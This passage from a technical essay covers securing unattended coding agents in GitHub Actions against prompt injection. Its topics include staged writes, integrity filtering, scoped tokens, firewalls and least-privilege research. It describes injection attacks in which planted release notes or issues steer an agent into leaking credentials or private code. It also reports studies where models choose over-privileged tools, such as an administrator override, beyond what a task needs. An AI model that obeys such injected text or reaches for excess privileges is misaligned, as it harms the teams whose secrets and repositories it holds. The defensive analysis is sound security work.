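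Jobs that each follow the rules can still break them in combination, as Cline's issue-sorting and release jobs reportedly did by sharing a package cache. Under Meta's rule, a fresh input counts as a new session, but this helps only if no file, cache or note from the first session reaches the second unchecked.

A more practical objection is that most useful agents break these rules. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, says that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. His examples include invoices and customer records as private data, and customer emails as untrusted input. An agent that answers customers' questions about their invoices needs both, as well as a way to reply. Scheduled runs also match one of the sought-after uses that Meta concedes its rule fits badly: background processes in which human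 approval is disruptive or ineffective.

The objection is strong for customer service but weaker for many programming jobs, which often have more access than they need. In the nightly job, an ordinary script could look up the sibling repositories' version numbers and pass only those to the agent, which would then need no access to the repositories. Tests that depend on the team's private packages could run in a separate job.

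For agents that need all three properties, Meta is researching whether other AI systems could take over the human's approval role. Such a system would also be a model reading text that an attacker influenced. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* broke most of the defences they were tried on, so it is hard to rely on a second model alone for validation. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi favours isolation, staged review and narrowly scoped credentials over trying to filter out injected text.

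### Which read permissions to limit

Read-only access is a sound default for an unattended agent. It prevents the changes that could spread furthest from the nightly job, such as a tampered release or a workflow altered to collect secrets. It is also a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because if the agent lacks a permission it needs, the job usually fails and the team can see why. But unneeded read access causes no such failure, so the team may never notice that the engineer's token lets the agent read the whole organisation's code.

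The team should therefore limit what the agent can read as deliberately as what it can write, starting with the list of repositories. A token that covers only the project is best, but if the agent must read the sibling repositories itself, a fine-grained token can grant access to them by name. A fine-grained token still leaves every public repository readable, and Haulos points out in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that GitHub App credentials don't restrict access to public repositories either. He also warns that a personal token can allow its holder to create new repositories, where a hijacked agent could publish what it has read.

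The nightly job needs to read code, issues and pull requests within a repository. GitHub's "read-all" shorthand, which GitHub describes as useful for inspection workflows, grants read access in every standard area, including deployments and packages. The job doesn't need most of that access.

An agentic workflow can grant some of the most sensitive permissions only as read permissions. With a GitHub App, a team can let the agent read secret-scanning alerts, which report credentials that GitHub has found in the code. Other read permissions cover an organisation's members, self-hosted runners and personal access tokens. A reviewer who searches the workflow file only for the word "write" would miss all of these.

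The runner also needs to limit what the agent can read. In Microsoft's demonstrated attack on Claude Code's GitHub action, the agent obtained the model API key through a tool that could only read files. The team can restrict such a tool to the project's folder, but the shell needs the same limit, which the operating system has to enforce.

MCP Directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that started its run. The nightly job may have good reason to read two or three others, so its alert should fire for any repository not on the team's list. The team can use the alert to identify which token to revoke and which pull request to take down, but an alert can't retrieve a leaked file.

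## How can an agent change a repository without holding write access?

The nightly agent needs to produce one pull request, which it can do with a read-only token. It saves its edits to a file, and after it stops, a separate job with a write token opens the pull request. In this pattern, called a staged write, the agent proposes a change as data, and another component checks it and carries it out. An attacker who steers the agent can still influence what it proposes, but has no token to push with and can't skip the checks.

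GitHub's agentic workflows, released as a public preview on June 11, 2026 (GitHub, 2026), follow this design. A team writes a task's instructions and settings in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow with several jobs.

### From the agent's request to a pull request

GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the order of a run:

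1. The first jobs check that whoever started the run has a suitable role, and clean up the text of the event that started it. A scheduled run has no such text.
2. The agent job copies the repository onto the runner and starts the agent with read-only permissions. When the agent wants to change something on GitHub, it calls a tool that only adds the request to a file.
3. After the agent stops, the job searches its files for the workflow's known secrets, blanks out exact matches, and uploads the requests and the edited code.
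4. A detection job gives these to a second AI agent, with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it finds any, the workflow fails and nothing reaches GitHub.
5. Output jobs check the requests against the team's limits and carry them out. Each has write permission only for its own kind of change.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, expresses the central rule as a condition on sets of permissions:

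permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅.

The agent's job must have none of the listed write permissions. A script can check this in the compiled workflow file without any information about the model. The specification also requires jobs to pass requests to each other as uploaded files, never through a shared folder. OpenAI's two-phase Codex workflow had no such rule, and an instruction file in the shared folder steered its second phase.

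GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes the last step for code, which turns the agent's commits into a pull request. The commits become a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines. The output job applies the patch to a new branch in its own copy of the repository and opens the pull request. By default, a run can open one pull request, which can change at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes. It opens as a draft, and the agent can't override that setting.

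### The attack each part addresses

| Part | What it is meant to prevent | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | Reading secrets from other programs on the runner | A container system and kernel without exploitable flaws |
| API proxy | Theft of the model API key | A spending limit, because code in the container can still use the model |
| MCP gateway | Theft of the MCP servers' tokens | Tokens that can't read more than the task needs |
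| Firewall | Sending data to an attacker's server | Allowed sites where strangers can't see what the agent requests |
| Staged writes | Direct pushes, altered workflows and floods of comments | A short list of permitted outputs |
| Detection job | Harmful content that fits within the limits | A second model that the same text doesn't fool |

The container addresses the weakness that let Guan and Microsoft read keys from the harness and an MCP server. Those programs now run elsewhere or never receive the keys. But isolation is awkward for coding agents because they need the compilers and other tools installed on the runner. GitHub therefore shows the agent the runner's own files, mostly read-only, and covers selected paths with empty folders. According to *Security Architecture*, the home folder stays writable in this mode. Programs often save logins there, so a team shouldn't let an earlier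 step leave a credential in it.

The agent sends its model requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. GitHub warns that the proxy can't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. If the nightly test suite loads a malicious package, the package could therefore run up a bill on the team's account, but it couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere.

The gateway similarly starts the MCP servers in their own containers and is the only component that can read their tokens. It can't compensate for a token that grants too much access, as in GitLost.

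The firewall covers everything in the agent's container, including shell commands and test code. The team's list of allowed domains determines which sites the firewall lets through and which web addresses GitHub keeps when it cleans up text for the agent. Adding a site so that a package can download from it therefore loosens both controls.

The changes an agent can stage depend on which outputs the team declares. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* sets a default limit of one per run for most kinds of change to issues. If the team leaves out the list of outputs, GitHub automatically turns on issue creation, also with a limit of one. The team has to switch this output off explicitly, because in a public repository one issue is enough to publish a private file.

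Output filters remove unwanted web addresses and known secrets. They have the same weakness as the scanner in the Copilot attack, and according to the specification, new formats and disguised credentials may get through.

The detection job is the hardest part to assess. By default it runs on the same engine as the agent, with a prompt about security, and it reads a patch and text that an attacker may have influenced. Unlike the first agent, it can't write anything, and it looks for attacks instead of trying to finish a task. The small model in Nakibly and Babo's study did better at screening than at working, but the attackers there weren't trying to fool a screening step, and neither of GitHub's descriptions of the architecture gives success rates for the detection job. Teams can also add ordinary scanners and their own scripts to the job, and a fixed script won't follow instructions hidden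 in the text it checks.

### Integrity filtering and the reports it removes

Staged writes limit what an agent can send out, while integrity filtering limits what it reads, based on who wrote the text and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes four levels that a team can require.

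| Level | What the agent can read | A job it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch | Code review and refactoring |
| Approved | Also text by owners, members and collaborators | Updating documentation |
| Unapproved | Also text by other contributors, including first-time ones | Sorting new issues |
| None | Also text by people with no history in the project | Jobs that must hear from everyone |

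The gateway applies the filter to each tool's response, so the model never receives the excluded text. The default for public repositories is "approved", which would keep out most of the attacks described so far, because nearly all of them came from strangers. Rephrasing an attack doesn't help, because the filter doesn't depend on wording.

Behind the levels is an older security model called decentralised information flow control. Each item *x* has two sets of tags: *S*ₓ records which private sources it came from, and *I*ₓ records how far it can be trusted. The agent *A* has its own two sets. The agent may read *x* only if

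*S*ₓ ⊆ *S*_A and *I*ₓ ⊇ *I*_A,

and may write to *x* only if

*S*ₓ ⊇ *S*_A and *I*ₓ ⊆ *I*_A.

Suppose the nightly agent requires the "approved" tag. A stranger's comment lacks the tag, so the agent can't read it. Now suppose the team lets the agent read a private repository, which adds that repository's tag to *S*_A. A public pull request has no secrecy tags, so *S*ₓ no longer contains *S*_A and the rule forbids the agent from writing there. This second rule would have stopped GitLost even if the model had been completely fooled. GitHub Next says the workflows record secrecy tags but don't yet enforce them, so integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

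The filter's main drawback is that it removes useful text along with the attacks. Many bug reports come from people who have never contributed to the project, and an agent that sorts new issues needs to read them. GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level for this job, which still leaves out people with no history. GitHub's *Example*, a sample maintenance workflow, uses that level and relies on its short list of permitted outputs to limit the damage. A mislabelled issue does little harm there, but the same level would be much riskier for an agent that could propose code.

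Maintainers can let individual items through with a label or an emoji reaction. They have to read each item first, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save. A maintainer could also approve an issue without noticing a hidden HTML comment in it. *Security Architecture* gives an example in which the clean-up of event text turns an HTML comment into plain text in parentheses, so its words still reach the model. An issue's author can also edit it after approval, and GitHub Next doesn't explain whether an edit cancels the approval.

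The filter has two other gaps that matter for the nightly job. It treats content from maintainers' accounts as "approved", so an attacker who takes over one of those accounts can get past it. For now, it also covers only content on GitHub, so it doesn't check release notes on a package's own website.

### Credentials that exist only while a job runs

A proxy hides a stored key from the agent but doesn't protect it between runs. OpenID Connect removes the need for a stored key. The job gets a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the repository and workflow, and sends it to the service it needs to use. The service checks the signature, confirms that the statement matches a rule the team registered earlier, and returns a short-lived token.

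The nightly job can use this method for two of its credentials. GitHub describes running Claude Code on a schedule in an agentic workflow with either an Anthropic API key or workload identity federation, Anthropic's version of this exchange. Through trusted publishing, the npm registry accepts releases without a stored token from a workflow that the maintainers have registered. GitHub considers removing long-lived credentials the most effective step a team can take against attacks that spread through packages. Teams that use GitHub Copilot's command-line agent in Actions can also drop a personal access token, because the agent now works with the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN.

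With short-lived credentials, the risk shifts to the registered rule. If the rule accepts any workflow in the repository, an attacker who controls any job can use it to request a publishing token. The rule should name only the release workflow, and the agent should never run in that workflow. Since May 2026, npm has also let maintainers require a separate approval, with two-factor authentication, before a new version becomes available. This staged write for packages would stop an attacker who had obtained a valid publishing token from releasing a new version.

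### Copilot, Codex and Claude Code compared

The tests by Guan, Microsoft, Novee and NVIDIA show how far three vendors' own setups separate proposing an action from carrying it out. The table describes each setup either as the researchers found it or as the vendor later changed it.

| Setup | Who writes to GitHub | Secrets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's coding agent | The agent's own run, by pushing to a pull request | Removed from the shell, but Guan found them in other programs | A firewall with a list of destinations that includes GitHub |
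| Codex in OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow | A second job, which applies the label | The first job has no GitHub token | Codex can run with internet access off, as in NVIDIA's test |
| Claude Code's GitHub action | The agent's own run, with the Claude GitHub App's token by default | Hidden from shell commands if outsiders can start the workflow | A list of sites for the web tool, but no limit on the shell by default |
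| GitHub's agentic workflows | A later job, within declared limits | In containers the agent can't read | One list for everything in the agent's container |

OpenAI's workflow is closest to GitHub's design, though it covers one narrow task. The other two rely on the credential and the model while the agent is running. In all four setups, the team can use GitHub's branch rules to require a review before anything reaches the default branch, provided the token's owner can't bypass them. Agentic workflows also put each proposal on a new branch, and a team that lets the agent add to existing pull requests can limit it to those with a certain label or title.

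A team can choose its agent mostly independently of its setup, because Copilot, Codex and Claude can all run inside GitHub's agentic workflows. A team that prefers Claude's answers can use it without accepting the defaults of Anthropic's action.

### What GitHub has shipped from its 2026 roadmap

Many teams will keep running agents in ordinary Actions jobs, where everything on the runner shares one level of trust. On March 26, GitHub (2026) published a plan to tighten security in these jobs.

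| Planned change | Target for the first release | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what can start a workflow | Preview in 3–6 months | Preview on June 18, 2026, and since then a full release |
| Firewall for GitHub's own runners | Preview in 6–9 months | A technical preview that records traffic but doesn't block it |
| Secrets tied to one branch or workflow | Preview in 3–6 months | Missing from GitHub's summary of changes up to July |
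| Locked versions of every action a workflow uses | Preview in 3–6 months | Missing from the same summary |
| Live data about what each run does | Preview in 3–6 months | Missing from the same summary |
| Managing secrets as a separate permission | Full release in 3–6 months | Missing from the same summary |

GitHub's summary covers changes aimed at attacks on packages, so an item missing from it may have appeared elsewhere or later. Teams should check that these features are available before planning around them.

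The firewall matters most for unattended agents. GitHub plans to run it outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't switch it off. The firewall in agentic workflows runs on the same machine as the agent and relies on the container to isolate the agent. Until the external firewall can block traffic, teams can buy blocking from vendors such as StepSecurity, which extended its blocking mode to GitHub's Windows and macOS runners in July 2026.

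GitHub has also changed several defaults. Since June, its standard action for copying a repository has refused common ways of running a stranger's code in a privileged workflow. GitHub later extended this to older versions of the action. Teams that pin the action to an exact version still have to update it themselves, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. GitHub also plans to block the pull_request_target trigger by default in public repositories starting December 2, 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) stresses that many of the year's changes alter defaults instead of adding options, so they also protect teams that never open the settings.

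Most of these defaults don't protect scheduled jobs. For example, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) stops workflows that outsiders can trigger from altering the cache that trusted workflows later load, which is the attack route Khan described at Cline. But a schedule counts as a trusted trigger, so the nightly agent can presumably still write to that cache unless the team restricts it with the newer cache-mode setting.

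### Rebuilding the nightly job

Suppose the project uses npm and the team moves its job to an agentic workflow. Before the agent starts, an ordinary script runs in a separate job. The script downloads release notes from a fixed list of sites and uses a read-only token for the sibling repositories to look up a few version numbers there. It passes only the text of the notes and the version numbers to the agent.

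| | Original job | Rebuilt job |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on this repository | The agent can read and write in every area | The agent can read code, issues and pull requests, and an output job can write code and pull requests |
| Other repositories | Everything the engineer can reach | None for the agent, which gets a few version numbers |
| Secrets the agent can reach | The job token, the model API key, the registry token and the engineer's classic token | At most a read-only job token |
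| Destinations | Any address | The model through the proxy, GitHub through the gateway, and the public npm registry |
| Issues it reads | All open issues | Issues by members, and others that a maintainer has labelled |
| Permitted outputs | Anything the tokens permit | One draft pull request that changes two files |

With GitHub's defaults, this nightly job would fail whenever it found an update, because it has to edit a package manifest (the file that lists a project's dependencies). Agentic workflows refuse patches that touch protected files, which include manifests, instruction files such as AGENTS.md and everything in the folder that holds workflows. Turning the protection off would also let the agent propose new instructions for itself. The better fix is to exempt the manifest and its lock file, which records exact versions, and to list those two files as the only ones a patch can change.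 GitHub checks the protected files and the list of allowed files independently, and a patch has to pass both checks.

An npm manifest can also define the commands that run a project's tests, so an agent with permission to edit it can change more than version numbers. The team can add a short script to the detection job to reject any patch that changes a command, adds a package or changes where a package comes from. The script would compare text without using a model.

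### One planted page, tried on both jobs

We assume that a package's release notes contain instructions and that the model obeys all of them. We derived the outcomes from the settings above, not from a test.

| What the instructions ask for | Original job | Rebuilt job |
|---|---|---|
| Collect credentials and send them to a server | The attacker gets all four | The agent finds little, and the firewall blocks and records the attempt |
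| Copy private code into the pull request | The code is public until somebody notices | The agent can reveal only a few version numbers |
| Alter a workflow so that it collects secrets | Possible if the engineer's token covers workflow files, since the job token can't | The output job refuses the patch |
| Publish a tampered release | The registry token allows it | The run has no publishing token |
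| Add a malicious package | It appears in the pull request | The team's script rejects the patch |
| Move a real dependency to a malicious new version | It appears in the pull request | It appears in the pull request |

The page reaches the model in both jobs and is equally likely to mislead it. In the original job, the attacker's gains depend on what they think to ask for. In the rebuilt job, the attacker can only make the agent do its normal work badly, and a maintainer still has to accept the result.

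### What still gets through

The last row describes a serious attack, in which somebody takes over a real package and releases a harmful version. The agent's job is to update packages, so it may choose that version, and persuasive release notes make this more likely. The pull request changes one version number and looks like any other. Waiting before updating helps, because other people often discover a malicious release within days. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has delayed ordinary updates until a release has been available for at least three days, but security fixes still go ahead at once. The team's script could apply the same rule.

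Running the tests is a second risk. When the agent runs them in its container, a harmful package can steal almost nothing. Pull requests from agentic workflows don't start the project's own test workflow by default, so a team will probably want to add a token that starts it. Because the new branch is in the project's own repository, that workflow receives any secrets it refers to, and a harmful package could steal them before anyone has reviewed the change. This would undo much of the rebuild, so the team should give the workflow a read-only token and no secrets. If the tests need private packages, an earlier job can download them and pass them on without the registry token.

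Human review is the final check, but it has weaknesses the architecture can't fix. A maintainer who has merged two hundred harmless updates has little reason to study the next one, and a single update can change hundreds of lines in a lock file. Combining a week's updates into one pull request means fewer but longer reviews. Automated checks on the patch help more because they leave the maintainer with a question a person can answer, such as whether the project needs this version at all.

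An agent can also leak data through allowed destinations. This one can reach the npm registry, where anyone can publish a package and see how often it is downloaded. Novee's leak through Hugging Face worked because that site also lets anyone publish and see download counts. The risk is tolerable here because the rebuilt job has little worth leaking. If the team later lets the agent read private code, the team should remove the registry from the list of allowed destinations and have the script download the packages beforehand.

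### What the separation costs

The original job took an afternoon to set up. The rebuilt one needs a download script, a patch check, a list of destinations, a test workflow without secrets, and a routine for labelling outsiders' issues. The team also has to recompile the workflow whenever it changes the settings, and GitHub may change those settings too because the product is still in preview.

Some builds will fail because packages sometimes download extra files from their own servers during installation, and the firewall blocks any server that isn't on the list. Version 12 of npm will cause more failures because it doesn't run installation scripts unless the team approves them. Someone has to read the firewall's log in the morning and decide whether each blocked address is legitimate. The agent shouldn't decide, since an injected instruction could have caused the request. Updates that require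 changes to the project's own code will also fail, because the patch can touch only two files, and a person will have to make those updates.

The wait also delays updates. If a package releases a version at noon on Monday, the original job proposes it at 2 a.m. on Tuesday and a maintainer can merge it at 9 a.m., 21 hours after the release. With a three-day wait, the version becomes eligible at noon on Thursday, the job proposes it early on Friday, and the maintainer sees it at 9 a.m., 93 hours after the release. This delay hardly matters for an ordinary update but could matter for a security fix, so the script needs an exception for security fixes. An attacker could try to exploit the exception by describing a malicious release as a security fix, so the script should use a vulnerability database to identify security fixes and ignore the release notes.

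The detection job adds a second model call on nights when the agent proposes something. This costs little for one nightly run, but GitHub warns that agentic workflows that run on every pull request can build up large bills unnoticed.

A team may decide that this is too much work for a few version numbers. Dependabot already opens such pull requests without an agent reading strangers' text. The extra setup is worthwhile only if the agent's reading of the release notes changes which updates the team accepts.

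## Can permissions be fitted to each task automatically?

The nightly job does the same work each time, so its team can write its permissions once. Most coding agents get a different task each time, and a fixed permission set has to cover every task. If an agent does ten kinds of task, and each kind needs three permissions that no other kind needs, the fixed set contains thirty. During any one task, the agent doesn't need twenty-seven of them, but an injected instruction can still use them.

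Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe this problem for an assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server. A classic token with the "repo" scope lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two reading tools. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, so the writing tools can't be removed permanently. They also cite a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows.

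The same action can be proper for one request and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent skill that analyses a repository, collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to an outside address. This is fine if the user asked for all of it, but excessive if they only wanted a local summary of risky commits. The paper calls an action over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it. By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) were over-privileged for some task.

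### Agents often choose a stronger tool than they need

An agent with too many permissions could still use only the ones it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three have ordinary privileges and three have broader ones, such as the power to skip validation. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call works. An agent fails the test if, within five turns, it calls a tool with broader privileges before trying all three ordinary ones.

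Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. In the coding scenarios, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GPT-5.2 at 13.4%. These percentages are consistent with about 67 coding scenarios, in which case Claude failed about four. In one of the coding scenarios, the user asked for a higher request limit on a service in a test environment. Qwen3-4B immediately called an administrator's override, although three tools for changing that environment were available.

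The agents chose powerful tools much more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. This matters for unattended runs because servers are often briefly unavailable and nobody is there to notice the agent switching tools. An attacker who could cause such errors might not need to plant any text to get an agent to use a powerful tool, though the study didn't test this.

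Yang and colleagues found that instructing models to prefer minimal permissions reduced over-privileged choices, but less so after tools had failed. General safety training didn't reliably help. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training a model to try ordinary tools first worked better. The researchers gave it 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools and 0.3 for trying all of them before using a powerful one, and deducted 1 point for using a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its general abilities barely changed. However, in both the training scenarios and the test, ordinary tools fail once and then work, so the model may have learned to retry failed calls more than to compare privileges.

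A simpler option is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model that improved most. Labels in the same format that gave response times did not have this effect.

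On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had each failed once. The original test doesn't count a switch at that point as a failure, even though calling an ordinary tool again would have worked. Combining the labels with the instruction helped more. In the best case, a model completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. The rest were either unfinished or completed with a powerful tool it didn't need. The labels also have to come from a trusted source, since a malicious MCP server could describe its own tools as harmless.

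Training, instructions and labels all work by influencing the model, which an attacker can also influence. The remaining approaches in this section mostly enforce limits outside the model.

### Rules on a tool's arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments, the values that the model fills in, meet certain conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try to finish the task another way.

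Suppose the nightly agent looks up version numbers itself, with a tool that takes an owner, a repository and a file path. The team could write this rule:

`allow read_file when owner == "team" and repo in ["web", "mobile"] and path == "package.json"`

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read package.json in team/web | Allowed | All three arguments match |
| Read package.json in team/payroll | Blocked | The repository isn't listed |
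| Read the deployment settings in team/web | Blocked | The path is different |
| Search all of the team's code | Blocked | No rule allows the search tool |

A fine-grained GitHub token could keep the agent out of the payroll repository, but it would let the agent read every file in the other two. The argument rule is therefore narrower than any token the team can create. It is also easier to get around, because an agent that finds the token on the runner can use it directly, without going through the tool.

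A loosely written rule can allow more than the team intended. If the team wrote a pattern that accepted any path containing "package.json", the agent could read files in folders the team never considered. Some arguments can't be restricted much. A rule can specify the repository where the agent opens a pull request, but the description has to be free text, which could include private data.

Nobody wants to write such rules for every new task, so Progent has a model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

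*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, ordinary software for checking logical formulas, determines whether this is true. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink unless a person approves an expansion or a setting allows it automatically.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The first policy, without later changes, reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

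The main results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, which the researchers chose as a worst case. The solver's check prevents nothing in that setting, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well a model writes policies. The guarantee applies when somebody can refuse an expansion or when the system refuses all of them. A nightly job would have to refuse them all, which was also the safest automatic setting.

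Refusing every expansion of an agent's permissions can stop legitimate work. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The initial policy lets the agent search for that email and nothing else. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so an agent that can't get more permissions has to stop after reading it.

### The smallest set of scopes

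MiniScope fits permissions to a task by choosing among the OAuth scopes that a service offers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope works out which scopes contain others, then uses an integer program to choose among the remaining options. In a simple program of this kind, each scope *s* has a cost *c*ₛ, and *x*ₛ is 1 if the program selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises

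Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ,

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call the task needs.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, a service might have one scope for reading every file in one repository and another for reading only the dependency lists of all repositories. Either would let the nightly agent look up a version number in that repository, and neither contains the other. The program selects the first if scopes are weighted by the number of repositories they cover, but may select the second if they are weighted by how sensitive the files are. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes a security decision. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique.

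The result also can't be narrower than the scopes on offer, which is a problem with broad ones such as GitHub's "repo" scope.

### Showing a tool only when the next step needs it

An agent writing a summary doesn't need to see a tool for deleting files. AgenTRIM restricts the tools an agent sees at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a similar method, risk-aware causal gating, which also requires authorisation for risky tools.

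Each tool has a machine-readable description of what must be true before the agent uses it, what it makes true, how risky it is, and which facts authorise its use. The software plans a route from the current state to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established the authorising facts. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after the recipient has been confirmed.

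The planner chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the route's total risk. A high-risk tool counts as 4 and a reading tool as 0. A one-step route that deletes something scores 1 + 4λ and a six-step route without risky tools scores 6, so the planner chooses the longer route if λ is above 1.25.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 synthetic tasks involving email, calendars and files. The agent was a simple program that followed every injected instruction if the right tool was visible to it.

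| What the agent sees | Tasks completed | Injected high-risk calls that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 100% | 100% |
| Tools whose descriptions match the request | 100% | 100% |
| Tools that could run now | 100% | 75% |
| Tools for the next step, whatever their risk | 100% | 25% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% |

With the lower λ, the planner chose short, risky routes that the authorisation check blocked, so half of the tasks that required an authorised action failed. Seven real models gave the same result as the simple program, with the rate of injected high-risk calls falling from 25% to zero when λ was 2. The models also used about 17% more tokens because they needed extra steps to get authorisation.

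The zeros mostly follow from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness has removed. The more informative finding is that hiding the tools didn't prevent legitimate work, though this held only on tasks where the software had an exact description of what every tool did. Somebody has to write those descriptions and keep them accurate.

Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that their method doesn't control what the agent does with a tool once the tool is authorised. After Dana has been confirmed as a recipient, an injected instruction could still make the agent write to somebody else. A rule on the recipient's address would prevent this, so the two methods work better together. Their method also fails completely if text in an email can establish an authorising fact. In the nightly job, a tool for publishing releases could require a maintainer's approval. No web page could supply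 that approval, so the tool would never be available to the agent at night.

### Limits set before the agent reads anything

PAuth derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a similar system for coding agents. CapScope starts with a prediction of what the task will need, which the harness turns into an upper limit on the agent's permissions. This happens before any repository text or tool output is available, so an attacker's text can't raise the limit. If the agent gives part of the work to another agent, that agent's permissions are drawn from the same limit.

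Fitting permissions automatically is difficult because programming tasks are hard to predict. A user may ask an agent to fix a login page when the bug is in a shared library the user didn't mention. Permissions limited to the login page would block the fix, while permissions broad enough for any fix would give much less protection.

CaMeL also relies on the request, but it controls how data can affect the task. According to Shi and colleagues, it uses the trusted request to work out the steps and how data will move, so that untrusted data can't change the steps. In the nightly job, the steps could be to fetch the release notes, choose a version, edit the manifest, run the tests and propose the change. The release notes couldn't add a step that reads another repository, but they could still influence which version the agent chose and lead it to choose a malicious one.

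Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. CaMeL is probably a poor fit for debugging, where each step depends on what the last test printed. It is a much better fit for routine jobs with fixed steps, although a team could write most of those steps as an ordinary script and use the model only for the judgements in between.

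### Making authority expensive

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each loan draws on a budget that refills gradually. Stronger permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If it already has a fraction φ of the properties in that combination, the price is multiplied by

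1 / (1 − φ).

Suppose the forbidden combination is the one in Meta's Rule of Two. After the nightly agent reads a stranger's issue, it has one of the three properties, and the multiplier is 1.5. If it then reads a private repository, the multiplier rises to 3. The system would then refuse any request to post publicly, whatever the budget. Giving back the permission to read the repository wouldn't help, because the private text would still be in the model's input.

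The researchers present this as an idea to investigate and haven't tested it. Part of it depends on the model taking the price into account. The experiment with labelled tools suggests that models consider a stated price to some extent, but often stop doing so when lower-priced tools fail. The forbidden combinations and the budget would still work even if the model ignored the price, because a separate component enforces them.

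### Letting a model approve each action

Claude Code has an auto mode in which a model approves or blocks actions, so that developers don't have to answer every permission prompt. Their answers may not provide much protection anyway. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely correct, but users who approve almost every prompt may have stopped reading them.

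A model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, for instance whether a command makes sense for the task. But it makes mistakes at some rate, and a run gives it many opportunities to make them. As an illustration, suppose a gate of this kind wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions and misses 5% of harmful ones. In a run with 80 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrong block is

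1 − 0.995^80 ≈ 0.33.

On about one night in three, the job would lose some of its work or have to find another way to do it. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If a hijacked agent tried ten versions of a harmful action and the gate judged each independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 40%. Ending the run after the first block would prevent further attempts, but the team would then lose the whole night's work whenever the gate blocked a legitimate action.

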